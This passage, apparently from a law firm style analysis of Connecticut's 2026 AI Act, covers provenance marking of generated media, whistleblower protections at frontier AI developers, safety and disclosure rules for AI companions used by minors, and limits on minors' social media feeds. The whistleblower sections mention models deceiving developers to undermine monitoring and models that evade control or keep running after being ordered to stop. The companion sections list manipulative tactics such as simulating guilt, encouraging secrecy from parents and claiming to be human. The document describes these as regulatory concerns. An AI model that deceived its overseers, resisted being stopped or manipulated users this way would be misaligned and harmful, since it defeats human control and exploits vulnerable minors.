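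The Act does not define "commercially and technically reasonable". Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* paraphrases it as "commercially and technically feasible", which is a stricter standard. A marking method that doubled the time needed to make a video might be feasible, but a company could argue that it was not reasonable.

A company that leaves some content unmarked should be able to explain why. For example, the maker of a music generator might not mark three-second clips because they are too short for a reliable watermark. Test results, a record of the alternatives it tried and an estimate of their cost would make its explanation much stronger. It should also look at what its competitors do, because a large company would struggle to argue that nobody can reasonably mark speech when OpenAI has watermarked supported audio since July 2026.

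A mark that sometimes fails does not prove a violation, since the Act requires only that removal be difficult. The legislator who wrote California's 2026 amendments acknowledged that some methods could not yet withstand file compression, added noise or deliberate spoofing, in a statement published by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That acknowledgment supports a company whose watermark disappears after heavy editing, but the argument will weaken as the methods improve.

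Provenance data does not have to include trade secrets, confidential details of the system's design or information about an identifiable person. For example, a company can name its image generator in the record and omit the user's name.

### Three products

The maker of a hypothetical image generator with five million monthly users has to mark every picture, including those made on free accounts. If a user uploads a photo of an empty street and asks for a crowd, the system has materially altered the photo, so the result needs a mark too. If the user then posts the result on a social network that strips out metadata, the maker has not violated section 15 as long as it used reasonable methods. Neither the user nor the network has any duty under the section.

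#### An app built on another company's model

A greeting card app with 60,000 monthly users sends each request to a larger company's image model and returns the picture. Section 15 does not apply to the app's developer because the app is far below the threshold. If the app grew to two million users, the developer could argue that another company produced the generative AI system.

The model's maker might also argue that it is exempt, because Section 15 does not apply to "any business-to-business use, sale, licensing or distribution" of a system and the maker sells access to another business. If both arguments succeeded, nobody would have to mark the greeting cards that the app's two million users make. But the text also supports an answer the Attorney General could give, that the exclusion covers the sale to the developer but not the use of the model by the app's customers, who are ordinary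 consumers.

The cards may still carry a mark, because OpenAI includes signed metadata and a watermark in supported images that developers generate through its API. But a developer not covered by section 15 would not violate it if the app lost the metadata when resizing the images.

#### A photo editor that crops and sharpens

A photo editor that only crops and sharpens does not have to mark its output, even with eight million users. If it uses ordinary formulas, it isn't a generative AI system. An editor that sharpens by machine learning still doesn't have to mark its output, because the Act lists sharpening and cropping among the minor modifications that do not materially alter content, along with changes to brightness or color, resizing, format conversion and the removal of background noise.

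It is debatable whether a listed edit is always minor. The exception is for modifications that do not significantly change the "perceived content or meaning" of the content, and cropping one person out of a photo of a handshake could change its meaning. The question matters more for "application of a filter", which is also on the list, because photo apps use "filter" for anything from a sepia tint to software that makes a face look 40 years older. Aging a face that much is probably a material alteration, even if the app calls it a filter.

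If the editor's maker added a tool that removed people from photos and generated background to fill the gap, it would have to mark photos edited with that tool, but not photos that users only cropped.

### Business plans, games and upscalers

The exclusion for business-to-business use covers the image generator's plan for companies. If a Hartford insurer buys that plan and uses a generated picture of a family in a television advertisement, section 15 does not require a mark on the picture, even though consumers see it. The maker may still find it easier to mark every customer's images than to run two versions of its software.

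Products that "solely" provide video games or interactive experiences, which can include online shopping, are also exempt. A game that generates scenery as the player moves would qualify. A furniture shop's website that generates a view of a sofa in the customer's living room might also qualify. The Act does not define an interactive experience, and in ordinary English a conversation with an image generator is one. A court is unlikely to accept that reading, because it would exempt most of the products the legislature wrote the section to cover.

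The third exclusion is for systems that people use solely for upscaling, noise reduction or compression. An upscaler may invent detail in the faces when it enlarges an old photo, but its maker does not have to mark the result. A general image generator with an upscaling button does not qualify for the exclusion, because people also use it to make new pictures.

### What was left to do after California and the EU

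California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. The state amended it on September 30, the day before section 15 of Connecticut's act took effect, through SB 1000, which applied immediately. SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million users and the duty to offer users a visible label, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* (2026) compares Connecticut's act with the older version of California's, so a company below the old threshold that relied on that comparison could wrongly think it was exempt in California.

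The EU's rule is Article 50(2) of its AI Act. Systems on the market before August 2, 2026, had until December 2 to comply, and later ones had to comply from launch, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The table takes the text of SB 1000 from CalMatters (2026) and the EU penalties from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

| | Connecticut | California since September 30, 2026 | EU |
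|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | More than one million monthly users | None | None |
| Content | Images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Images, audio, video and text |
| Required mark | Data that let a consumer assess whether the system made or altered the content | Provider, system and version, time and date, unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content | Machine-readable mark showing that the content is artificial |
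| How durable | Difficult to remove, by reasonable methods | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove | Robust as far as technically feasible |
| Free checking tool | Not required | Required | Not specified in Article 50(2) |
| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per wilful violation | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

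If each unmarked image counted as a separate CUTPA violation, a company whose system failed to mark a million images in one day could face up to $5 billion in penalties, so a court would have good reason to count violations another way.

A company that already complied with California's law had almost nothing left to do for Connecticut. The mark California requires contains more information than Connecticut's and must be harder to remove, and the free tool lets consumers check it. Adapting to California's amendments took more work that autumn.

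Until 2029, California exempts systems designed primarily to help people with disabilities, but Connecticut has no such exemption. If an app that generates speech for people who cannot speak had more than a million users, its maker would have to mark the audio in Connecticut but not yet in California.

Compliance with the EU rule could leave more gaps. A company that relied on the grace period could lawfully leave images unmarked in Europe until December 2, two months after Connecticut's duty began. A company that marked images only for European users had to extend the marking to Connecticut. Otherwise, the same technology would usually satisfy both laws. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

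California's rules may also make Connecticut's marks more useful. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data and show users what they find, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Until then, consumers who suspect that a picture is AI-generated generally have to find a tool to check the picture themselves.

### What generators already embedded

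OpenAI had most of the necessary marking in place before October 1. It began adding C2PA metadata to images in 2024 and later to videos from its generator, Sora. In May 2026 it announced that images from ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and its API would also carry SynthID watermarks. It added the watermark to supported audio on July 31.

OpenAI's help page lists both marks for images and only the watermark for audio. The watermark should be enough for audio, because it counts as provenance data under the Act and OpenAI has a public tool that can detect it. The page does not list video, and it says coverage can vary by product, model and file type. Those gaps would violate section 15 only if OpenAI could reasonably have marked the content.

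OpenAI says the checking tool accepts images, audio files and PDFs. A consumer can use it to confirm that a picture with a mark came from OpenAI. If the tool finds no mark, it does not rule out OpenAI as the source, because the mark may have been lost, so the result does not prove that a picture is real.

OpenAI's announcement refers to the EU AI Act and does not mention Connecticut. On October 5, the company said it was extending its marking to text in the EU, a step that neither Connecticut nor California requires.

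Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the image-model company Black Forest Labs have signed the part of the EU code that covers marking, according to the European Commission (2026). The list of signatories on November 18 did not include Midjourney, an image generator. Signing is voluntary, and Midjourney may mark its images without having signed. A signature also does not prove that a company was marking the output of every product by October 1.

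## Developers of the largest AI models

Section 2 of the Act protects AI developers' employees who report that a very large model could cause a catastrophe. It does not regulate the models or require developers to test them, publish a safety plan or report anything to the state, so Davis Polk calls the section considerably narrower than similar laws in California and New York.

### Which developers the section covers

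A frontier developer is a person doing business in Connecticut who trains, starts training, or intends to train a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

Suppose a company used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and now plans another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. Neither run crosses the threshold, but the total does:

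8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 11 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The company became a frontier developer when it decided on the second run, because intending to exceed the threshold is enough. If it had trained two separate models with 8 × 10^25 operations each, it would have stayed below the threshold, which applies to each model separately.

The answer is less clear if the company downloaded the base model from another developer. Section 2 counts computing power "used for original training" without specifying who must have used it, which could put the company over the threshold. But the test covers computing power the developer "uses," and this company would have used only 3 × 10^25 operations. Hunton points out that Connecticut put the threshold in its definition of a frontier developer, while California put it in a definition of a frontier model. That difference supports counting only the company's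 own computing power. Otherwise, a hospital that slightly adjusted a very large downloaded model could become a frontier developer.

The word "intends" makes Connecticut's test broader than California's, which covers a person that "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, according to National Law Review. Some law firms' summaries omit the word, although the legal blog Inside Global Tech includes it. The Act does not specify how firm a plan must be. An approved budget and a contract for the necessary chips would be good evidence of intent, unlike a founder's remark about someday building a bigger model.

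Connecticut's test may also be narrower than California's in one respect, because its verbs are all in the present tense. A company that trained a very large model in 2025 and has no plans to train another could argue that it is no longer a frontier developer under Connecticut's law, though California's law would still cover it.

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. A frontier developer with $20 million in revenue is therefore large if its parent company has $2 billion.

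Only large frontier developers must set up an anonymous reporting channel, and they have until January 1, 2027 to do so. On that date, the $500 million revenue threshold will apply to 2026, the most recently completed year, so a fast-growing company could need the channel before its accountants have confirmed that it passed the threshold.

### How well the threshold tracks capability

Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as initial training, so Anthropic seems to count operations roughly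 as the Act does.

Those models alone would not make Anthropic a frontier developer, but a single larger run would. In the LessWrong discussion, commenter Vladimir Nesov suggests that Claude Fable 5.0 may have needed about 3 × 10^26 operations, and guesses that a run Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27. If the second guess is even roughly right, Anthropic's intention to carry out that run is enough to bring it under section 2.

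The threshold is less effective at covering companies that build highly capable models without planning a large training run. Better training methods make this easier every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 6 × 10^26 operations to train in late 2026 by using 10^26 a year later. The developer would then fall just outside the Act, which applies only above 10^26.

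A lower threshold would cover more developers, including smaller ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 operations because it could impose costs on smaller developers. He said leading models were trained with about 10^27 operations. That may be true of the very largest models, but Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude have typically been too high.

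Sacks's objection would be weaker against a lower threshold in section 2, because a small developer would only have to notify some employees of their rights and remove any retaliatory terms from its policies and contracts.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any needed updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Connecticut's Act does not require a similar review of section 2.

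### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
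- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight;
- do something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

A fall in share prices does not count toward the $1 billion, because the Act excludes equity from the property it covers. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in substantially similar form. If a chatbot repeats a dangerous recipe from a public website, for example, the risk from that recipe does not count.

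Morrison Foerster notes that Connecticut, unlike California and New York, does not include incidents in which a model is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user." If a model running a chemical plant keeps operating after someone orders it to stop, and its error kills 60 people, that may be neither a cyberattack nor the equivalent of murder, so the risk could fall outside Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk. The enacted text mentions loss of control only when defining which employees are covered, although CBIA lists it among the catastrophic risks in the bill.

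The Act never defines "frontier model," which causes a larger problem. The Connecticut General Assembly's April text tied catastrophic risk to a "foundation model," which the Act does define. If "frontier model" means what it does in California, a report about a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would not concern a catastrophic risk, even if the developer also had a larger model. An employee would then need to know how much computing power was used to train a model to know whether the Act protected a report about it.

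The alternative is to treat any foundation model made by a frontier developer as a frontier model. This reading fits the section's purpose better, since a smaller model could also help someone make a weapon. But the legislature changed the word, and a company could argue that lawmakers meant to narrow the definition.

### Which employees the section protects

A "covered employee" is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing at least one of four risks:

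- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that causes injury, death or property damage;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control over a model that causes injury or death;
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that undermines control or monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke deception.

A biologist at a frontier developer who tests whether a model can help make a virus is a covered employee, but an accountant at the same company usually is not, even if she learns of a dangerous test result. An outside tester working for another firm probably isn't either, because the definition covers only the frontier developer's employees.

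Section 2 bans policies and contracts that let a frontier developer punish any employee, including an accountant, for activity protected by section 31-51m, the state's general whistleblower statute, such as reporting a suspected violation of law to a public body. A separate ban protects covered employees who report a danger from a catastrophic risk. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reverses the two groups, writing that the catastrophic risk ban protects "any employee" and that the other protects covered employees of large frontier developers.

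CBIA objected to adding AI whistleblower rules to Connecticut's existing employee protections. The first ban does overlap with those protections, but the second fills a gap in them, because a dangerous model may not break any law, and an employee who warns a manager about it has not reported anything to a public body.

### What developers had to do by October 1

Since October 1, 2026, a frontier developer may not make, adopt, enforce or enter into a policy or contract that allows the retaliation described above. Because the ban covers enforcement, it also applies to older agreements. If a researcher's 2024 contract makes her forfeit her bonus for reporting a suspected crime to a public body, the developer can no longer use that clause against her. It is less clear whether the ban covers a confidentiality clause that forbids such reports but sets no penalty.

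The section prohibits rules, policies and contracts that allow retaliation, which is narrower than the ban on retaliation that Davis Polk describes. If a manager dismissed the biologist against written company policy, the company might not be violating the section. The Attorney General could argue that the company had an unwritten policy of allowing such dismissals, and several similar cases would strengthen that argument.

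The developer must also notify covered employees of their rights in one of two ways. It can keep a notice posted in every workplace, give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to those who work remotely. Or it can send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and get each one to acknowledge it. ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* mentions only the first method and describes it as required of all frontier developers.

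A developer that chose workplace notices had to post them by October 1. The Act sets no date for the first annual notice, so a developer that chose annual notices could argue that it has until the end of September 2027. Sending the notice immediately would be safer, since employees already have the rights it describes.

Section 2 also does not specify whether employees must work in Connecticut. A San Francisco developer might do business in the state by selling subscriptions but have no staff there. Read literally, the section would require it to notify its entire safety team in California. A court might be reluctant to apply a Connecticut employment rule to employees in California, but the developer could avoid the question by emailing them the notice once a year.

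### The anonymous channel due by January 1, 2027

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously within the company. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The ban on retaliatory policies sets a stricter test by requiring "reasonable cause" for that belief. An employee who is sincere but has badly misread a test result could therefore use the channel but lack that protection if the company identified her.

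The company must send the employee reasonable updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. A web form that gives each report a case number and password would let the employee check for updates anonymously. An ordinary suggestion box would not work because the company could not reply to an unknown author.

Section 2 does not require developers to "take immediate action to eliminate dangers," although Holland & Knight (2026) writes that they must. A company could investigate an employee's report, take no further action and still comply with the section if it told the employee that it had done nothing further.

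Officers and directors must receive the reports and updates at least quarterly, except for any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report. This makes it harder for a middle manager to hide a warning from them, but a detailed report may also reveal which employee wrote it, for example if only three people tested a model for biological risks.

### Penalties and injunctions

The maximum penalty of $1,000 per violation is 0.0002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Even if the company failed to notify 300 covered employees and each failure counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $300,000, or 0.06% of revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to influence a company of that size.

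An injunction could matter much more than the fine. The Attorney General can ask the court to order a company to remove a clause from its contracts or open a reporting channel. The company would have to obey during an appeal, because section 2 does not allow a court to suspend the order. If the state wins, it can also recover its investigation costs and reasonable attorneys' fees, which could easily exceed the fine.

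These remedies may do little for an employee who has lost her job, since the penalty goes to the state and section 2 does not expressly let her sue. Some other parts of the Act state that they create no private right of action, but section 2 does not, and it preserves other remedies "available at law or in equity." She might therefore have a claim under existing employment law, but she would have to establish it without much help from section 2.

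### What California already required

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest model for section 2. The table compares them.

| | Connecticut, section 2 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Company that only intends to train a model above 10^26 operations | Covered | Not covered |
| Model evading control | Not listed as a catastrophic risk | Listed |
| Anonymous channel at large developers | Required by January 1, 2027 | Already required |
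| Published safety documents | None | Transparency reports, plus a safety framework from large developers |
| Right of employees to sue | Not stated | Yes |
| Official annual report on employees' warnings | None | Begins January 1, 2027 |

An analysis for the California Assembly explains that SB 53 requires developers to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but does not set particular safety standards. Employees can compare those disclosures with what the company actually does, while section 2 of Connecticut's SB 5 gives them no such basis for comparison.

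California's annual report will include anonymized, combined information about reports from covered employees, according to ZwillGen. In Connecticut, a company's officers and directors may be the only people who learn how many reports its employees submitted.

Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* gives a maximum penalty of $1 million for each violation of the transparency, reporting and risk requirements in California's SB 53, compared with Connecticut's $1,000. For an employee who suffers retaliation, the more important difference is that California lets her sue.

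A company that already complied with California's SB 53 had little to add for Connecticut. Its anonymous reporting channel would probably be enough, because California also requires the company to share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. The company still needed to add Connecticut rights to its employee notice and check its policies and contracts, including those for employees outside its safety team, against section 31-51m.

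A company planning its first very large model had more to do, because Connecticut's whistleblower duties, unlike California's, apply before training starts. A developer that had prepared only for New York's RAISE Act also had to start from scratch on these duties, because the New York law has no comparable whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster.

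## Chatbot companions and social platforms used by minors

From January 1, 2027, Sections 4 to 6 of the Act set safety rules for chatbots that can keep up a relationship with a user, with stricter rules for users under 18. From January 1, 2028, Section 39 restricts the personalized feeds that online platforms show to minors. At the end of September 2026, companies had three months left to prepare for the chatbot rules and fifteen for the platform rules.

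*Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026) lists youth social media addiction among the harms the law was meant to reduce. It names Attorney General William Tong, who will enforce these rules, as one of the law's three main authors.

### What counts as an AI companion

An AI companion is any AI with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions." The definition depends on what the product can do, so a company cannot avoid it by calling the product an assistant. Section 4 lists seven exclusions, and a product is exempt only if it meets every condition of at least one of them.

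| Exclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Business chatbots | Used only for listed purposes, such as customer service, internal research or financial services, and not marketed to consumers as a companion |
| Video game features | Limited to replies about the game, and unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct or to keep up a conversation on unrelated topics |
| Stand-alone smart speakers | Work as voice assistants, and do not sustain a relationship or produce output likely to cause emotional attachment |
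| Educational tools | Used in school or instructional settings, designed solely for specific curriculum goals, with no open-ended companionship |
| Health support systems | Used solely for functions such as medication reminders, with no human-like features and no design to meet emotional needs |
| Narrow, task-specific tools | Deal with a discrete topic or function, and do not have discussion of mental health as their primary function |
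| Suppliers of a model or system to others | Excluded to the extent that they do not "solely determine" the use case, user interface or deployment context |

A bank's support bot falls under the first exclusion if customers use it only for help with their accounts and the bank does not advertise it as a companion.

A tutoring app that teaches algebra for a school course also falls outside the rules. If a parent buys the app for use at home, the company might have to argue about whether a home counts as an "instructional setting," but the exclusion for narrow tools would probably apply anyway. Both exclusions become doubtful if the app chats with the student about friends and the weekend after the lesson.

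The video game exclusion applies only to characters that "cannot" discuss self-harm or hold a conversation on topics unrelated to the game. A blacksmith character that can talk only about swords and quests qualifies, but one built on a general language model doesn't if players can get it to talk about their real lives.

A role-play app whose characters remember their users is clearly an AI companion. If users write their own characters, the operator might argue that the last exclusion applies because the operator does not "solely determine" the use case. That argument is weak because the exclusion distinguishes the person who receives the system from the "end users" who talk to it, which suggests that it protects companies further up the supply chain.

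A company that only licenses its model to the role-play app fits the exclusion's description of a supplier. It would still be an operator of any chatbot it offered to the public itself. Unlike vendors of hiring software, it does not have to give its customers the information they need to comply, so the app's operator would have to negotiate for that information.

#### General assistants with memory

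Lawyers disagreed most about general-purpose chatbots. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) said the law appeared to cover every such chatbot available to consumers. But it quoted a definition, covering any AI model that simulates human conversation, that is not in the enacted text and appears to predate the Senate's April amendment. International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026) repeated that definition.

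Working from the final wording, Morrison Foerster (2026) groups Connecticut with California, Georgia, New York, Oregon and Washington as states whose laws focus on systems designed to simulate human connection. It says Idaho's and Iowa's laws cover more products because they do not require a sustained relationship. The Future of Privacy Forum also calls Connecticut's definition more targeted than some others. But Sidley expects the rules to lead to age limits or redesigns for "many market LLMs" (the large language models behind general chatbots).

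Sidley's expectation fits the text better than a reading limited to products sold as companions. An assistant that remembers a user's job, illness and children's names and asks about them a week later is "able to" sustain something like a relationship, even if most people use it to write emails. The exclusion for business chatbots also supports Sidley's reading. It applies only if the chatbot is not marketed as a companion, a condition that would be unnecessary if the definition covered only products marketed as companions.

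The company could reply that a relationship requires more than memory, since a pharmacy's computer also stores records of its customers. The Act does not define "relationship". An operator whose assistant starts every conversation afresh has a better argument that the definition does not cover it, although a user who can reopen last month's chat may already be having "multiple interactions" with the assistant. An operator of a popular assistant with memory would be unwise to assume that the assistant is exempt.

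The rules protect only people who use a companion for personal purposes in Connecticut. They would not apply when an insurer's staff use the same chatbot to summarize claims.

### Duties toward all users

Every AI companion needs a safety protocol, which must do the following:

1. Use "evidence-based methods" to detect messages that clearly indicate a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence.
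2. Prevent the companion from encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence.
3. Refer a user who sends such a message to mental health resources, including the 988 lifeline.
4. If the user sends another such message after a referral, refer the user to mental health services in a way that follows clinical best practices.

The operator must post the protocol prominently on its website. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act does not define "evidence-based methods" or "clinical best practices." A filter that reacts to the word "suicide" but misses "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" would be hard to defend. Test results showing how many such messages the system catches would help an operator much more than a general statement about safety.

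The fourth step means the product has to keep a record of earlier referrals. Section 5 sets no time limit, so a referral in January could affect what the companion must do in June. The Act requires only referrals, so the operator does not have to call the police or tell a parent, even if the user threatens to hurt someone.

#### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to be human, including when someone asks. There is no exception for fiction, so a companion playing a human detective should not say yes if a user sincerely asks whether it is a real person. It is less clear whether the companion can mention the detective's childhood as part of the story.

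A separate duty to notify users applies only if the companion would lead a reasonable person to believe it was human. DLA Piper describes notices for all users without mentioning this condition. An app that sends messages from a realistic "girlfriend" with typing delays would probably meet the condition, but a plainly labelled assistant might not.

The operator can keep a written notice on the screen throughout the conversation. Otherwise, it must give a notice at the start of the first conversation in any 24-hour period and repeat it during continuous use, every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. In a conversation from 4:00 to 8:30 p.m., a 15-year-old would get notices at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and an adult would get them at 4 and 7.

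The hourly rule applies if the user "is younger than eighteen," whether or not the operator knows it, so an operator that used the three-hour interval for a teenager who had lied about her age would break the rule as written. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the hourly interval could become the default for everyone, and this wording is a good reason to adopt it. Operators could also avoid the problem by displaying a permanent notice.

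Hourly notices would also meet the repeat intervals Morrison Foerster reports for several other states. Washington and Georgia use the same intervals as Connecticut. California and Oregon require a notice every three hours for minors but only an initial one for adults. New York requires one at least every three hours for everyone.

### Extra rules for users under 18

Stricter rules apply once an operator "knows, or has reason to believe," that someone using the companion is a minor. The operator must then have safeguards, at or above industry standards, to prevent the companion from:

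- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, disordered eating or the unlawful use of alcohol or drugs;
- encouraging the user to harm others;
- discouraging the user from seeking help from a mental health professional or an appropriate adult;
- offering mental health services, with an exception for products designed to provide them;
- engaging in romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction;
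- using manipulative techniques intended to prolong the interaction.

The operator also may not optimize engagement in a way that disregards these limits.

To qualify for the exception for mental health products, developers must follow clinical best practices and establish who is accountable for harm. The product must state at the start of each interaction that it is not a licensed professional, and nobody may market it as a substitute for one. The version DLA Piper described also required peer-reviewed clinical trial data, but the enacted text does not.

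#### Manipulative techniques

Section 6 lists eight kinds of manipulation. A companion may not, for example, praise a minor excessively, build a romantic bond, encourage secrets from parents, or suggest that the user must buy something to keep the relationship going. It also may not simulate loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave. A role-play character that answers a 15-year-old's "I have to go to bed" with "Please don't leave me alone again" comes close to the example in the act.

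A harder case is a general assistant that ends a homework session with "Come back tomorrow and we'll do the next chapter." Suggesting that the student return is also on the list, but the list covers only techniques "intended to extend interaction," and the purpose of that message may be to finish the book.

It is also unclear whose intention counts when a language model produces a clingy reply that nobody wrote. An operator could say that it didn't intend the reply, but the Attorney General would have a good rebuttal if the operator had trained the model to maximize conversation length.

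#### Whether the rules amount to a ban

DLA Piper warned that the law might in practice ban chatbots for minors. The version it quoted barred operators from giving minors a companion chatbot if it was reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot was "capable of" harmful behavior. Almost any language model can produce a harmful answer if someone tries hard enough. DLA Piper noted that California's governor had vetoed a similar bill in 2025 because it might have kept children from using chatbots at all.

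The enacted version replaces the "capable of" wording with a requirement for preventive measures, so one bad answer does not prove a violation. Sidley's summary still quotes the earlier wording. The change makes operators much less likely to ban minors. However, the Act does not identify the "industry standards" that the measures must meet, and a small operator might still decide that excluding minors is cheaper than working out what they are.

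The legislature also dropped a proposed ban on prioritizing validation of a minor's beliefs over factual accuracy. DLA Piper had expected that provision to attract free speech challenges and claims of political bias.

#### Tools for parents

The operator must give minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings. It could start with a daily time limit and a settings page that a parent can open. The Act does not require the operator to let parents read conversations, and parental access to them might discourage a teenager from asking for help.

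### What operators must do about age

Sections 4 to 6 do not require age checks. An operator with no reason to believe a user is a minor does not have to apply the extra rules. But the Future of Privacy Forum says the standard may require operators to consider contextual signals as well as direct knowledge of a user's age.

Suppose a user of a general assistant enters a birth date that makes her 24. Over the next month, she asks for help with tenth-grade homework, complains about her school bus and mentions her sixteenth birthday party. Together, these messages give the operator reason to believe she is a minor. The homework question alone would not, because a parent or teacher might ask it.

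Under Section 6, an operator does not violate the conduct rules if it knew or had reason to believe, "before providing" the companion, that the user was at least 18. Read literally, this defense might let a false birth date protect the operator indefinitely, whatever the user later wrote. The better reading is that the operator provides the companion each time the user uses it, so its belief has to remain reasonable. Otherwise, one false date at sign-up would defeat most of the section.

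The defense also does not cover the duty to provide tools for parents, because its wording is limited to the conduct rules. An operator that relied only on the birth date could therefore violate that duty once it had reason to believe from the messages that she was a minor.

WilmerHale says the defense makes age assurance, meaning checking or estimating users' ages, more important. Asking for a birth date costs an operator little, but users can easily enter a false one. Software that estimates age from a user's messages would catch more minors, but it would also misclassify some adults. Checking identity documents is more reliable, though many adults would reasonably hesitate to give one to a role-play app.

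An operator could also apply the minors' rules to all users. This would suit a homework helper, since few adults want romance or excessive praise from one, but it would remove the main attraction of many role-play apps.

### Whether families can sue over section 6

Sections 5 and 6 both reserve enforcement to the Attorney General. Section 5 also excludes CUTPA's right to sue and rules out a private right of action, but section 6 does neither. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) writes that the Act allows private suits over minors' use of companions, but later in the same note says the Attorney General has "exclusive authority" over those rules.

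Under section 6, the rules "shall be enforced solely by the Attorney General," and a parent's CUTPA suit over a violation would be enforcement by someone else. The argument for allowing private suits is that the legislature worded neighboring sections differently and must have intended a different result. But Wiggin and Dana calls the three-part wording in other sections a "belt-and-suspenders approach," and if each part is enough on its own, section 6 does not need the other two.

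The bill's history is also evidence against a private right to sue. According to DLA Piper, the earlier version expressly allowed users, or the parents of minors, to sue within three years. The enacted text replaced that right with enforcement by the Attorney General.

Even if a court accepted the argument, a family would also have to show the financial loss that CUTPA requires. A parent who had paid for a subscription might be able to do so, but the most serious harm to a child would often be psychological.

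The omission could matter more in an ordinary negligence case. If a companion encouraged a 14-year-old to hurt himself, his parents could argue that section 6 shows what a careful operator should have done. The operator could answer a similar argument about the safety protocol by citing section 5, which says that nothing in it provides "the basis for a private right of action," but section 6 contains no such sentence.

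### Which platforms section 39 covers

A covered platform is one that recommends, selects or prioritizes posts by its users as "a significant part of the services offered." Posts can be text, images or video. The section excludes platforms that primarily help people sell goods and those that schools use under certain contracts.

The definition covers a video-sharing app but not a marketplace for used clothes. It may not cover an app that shares only audio recordings, because its list of posts does not include audio. Both parts of the Act could cover a role-play app if it recommends characters that other users have written and illustrated.

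The definition does not require personalization, although the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research describes it as if it did. A hobby forum that shows everyone the same list of popular posts is therefore probably covered. It would have to display health warnings, but the restriction on feeds would not affect it.

#### Feeds and parental consent

A platform may not show a user a feed based on information about that user or the user's device unless it meets one of several conditions. It can establish that the user is an adult, through an age check that is technically feasible and commercially reasonable. For a minor, it can get verifiable consent from a parent.

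Without consent, a 15-year-old could still use search, read private messages and see posts from accounts she had asked to follow. The platform could also show her posts chosen without using her past activity. It may not charge her more or give her worse service because of the restriction, unless compliance requires it.

A platform that collects information to check age or obtain consent must delete it immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires the platform to keep it. The platform could presumably keep the result, such as "adult," since otherwise it would have to check the same person every day. Unlike California and New York, Connecticut did not authorize an agency to issue rules on acceptable age checks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

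#### Default settings and warnings

By default, a minor's account is limited to one hour a day of personalized recommendations, even if a parent has consented to the feed. Other defaults stop strangers from viewing the minor's posts or messaging the minor, and hide content that violates the platform's own standards. Platforms may send notifications about recommended posts only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. Eastern time. Parents can change these hours and the daily limit.

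The platform must also display a warning, attributed to the Surgeon General, that social media is associated with significant mental health harms. On the first visit each day, the warning must fill at least 75% of the screen for 30 seconds, and the user cannot dismiss it. A smaller warning, which the user can close, appears after three hours of use that day and every hour after that.

The Act uses a different test of age for nearly every duty, so one age check may not answer every question:

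| Duty | Test of age | If the operator does not know the user's age |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly AI notice (section 5) | The user's actual age | The operator takes the risk |
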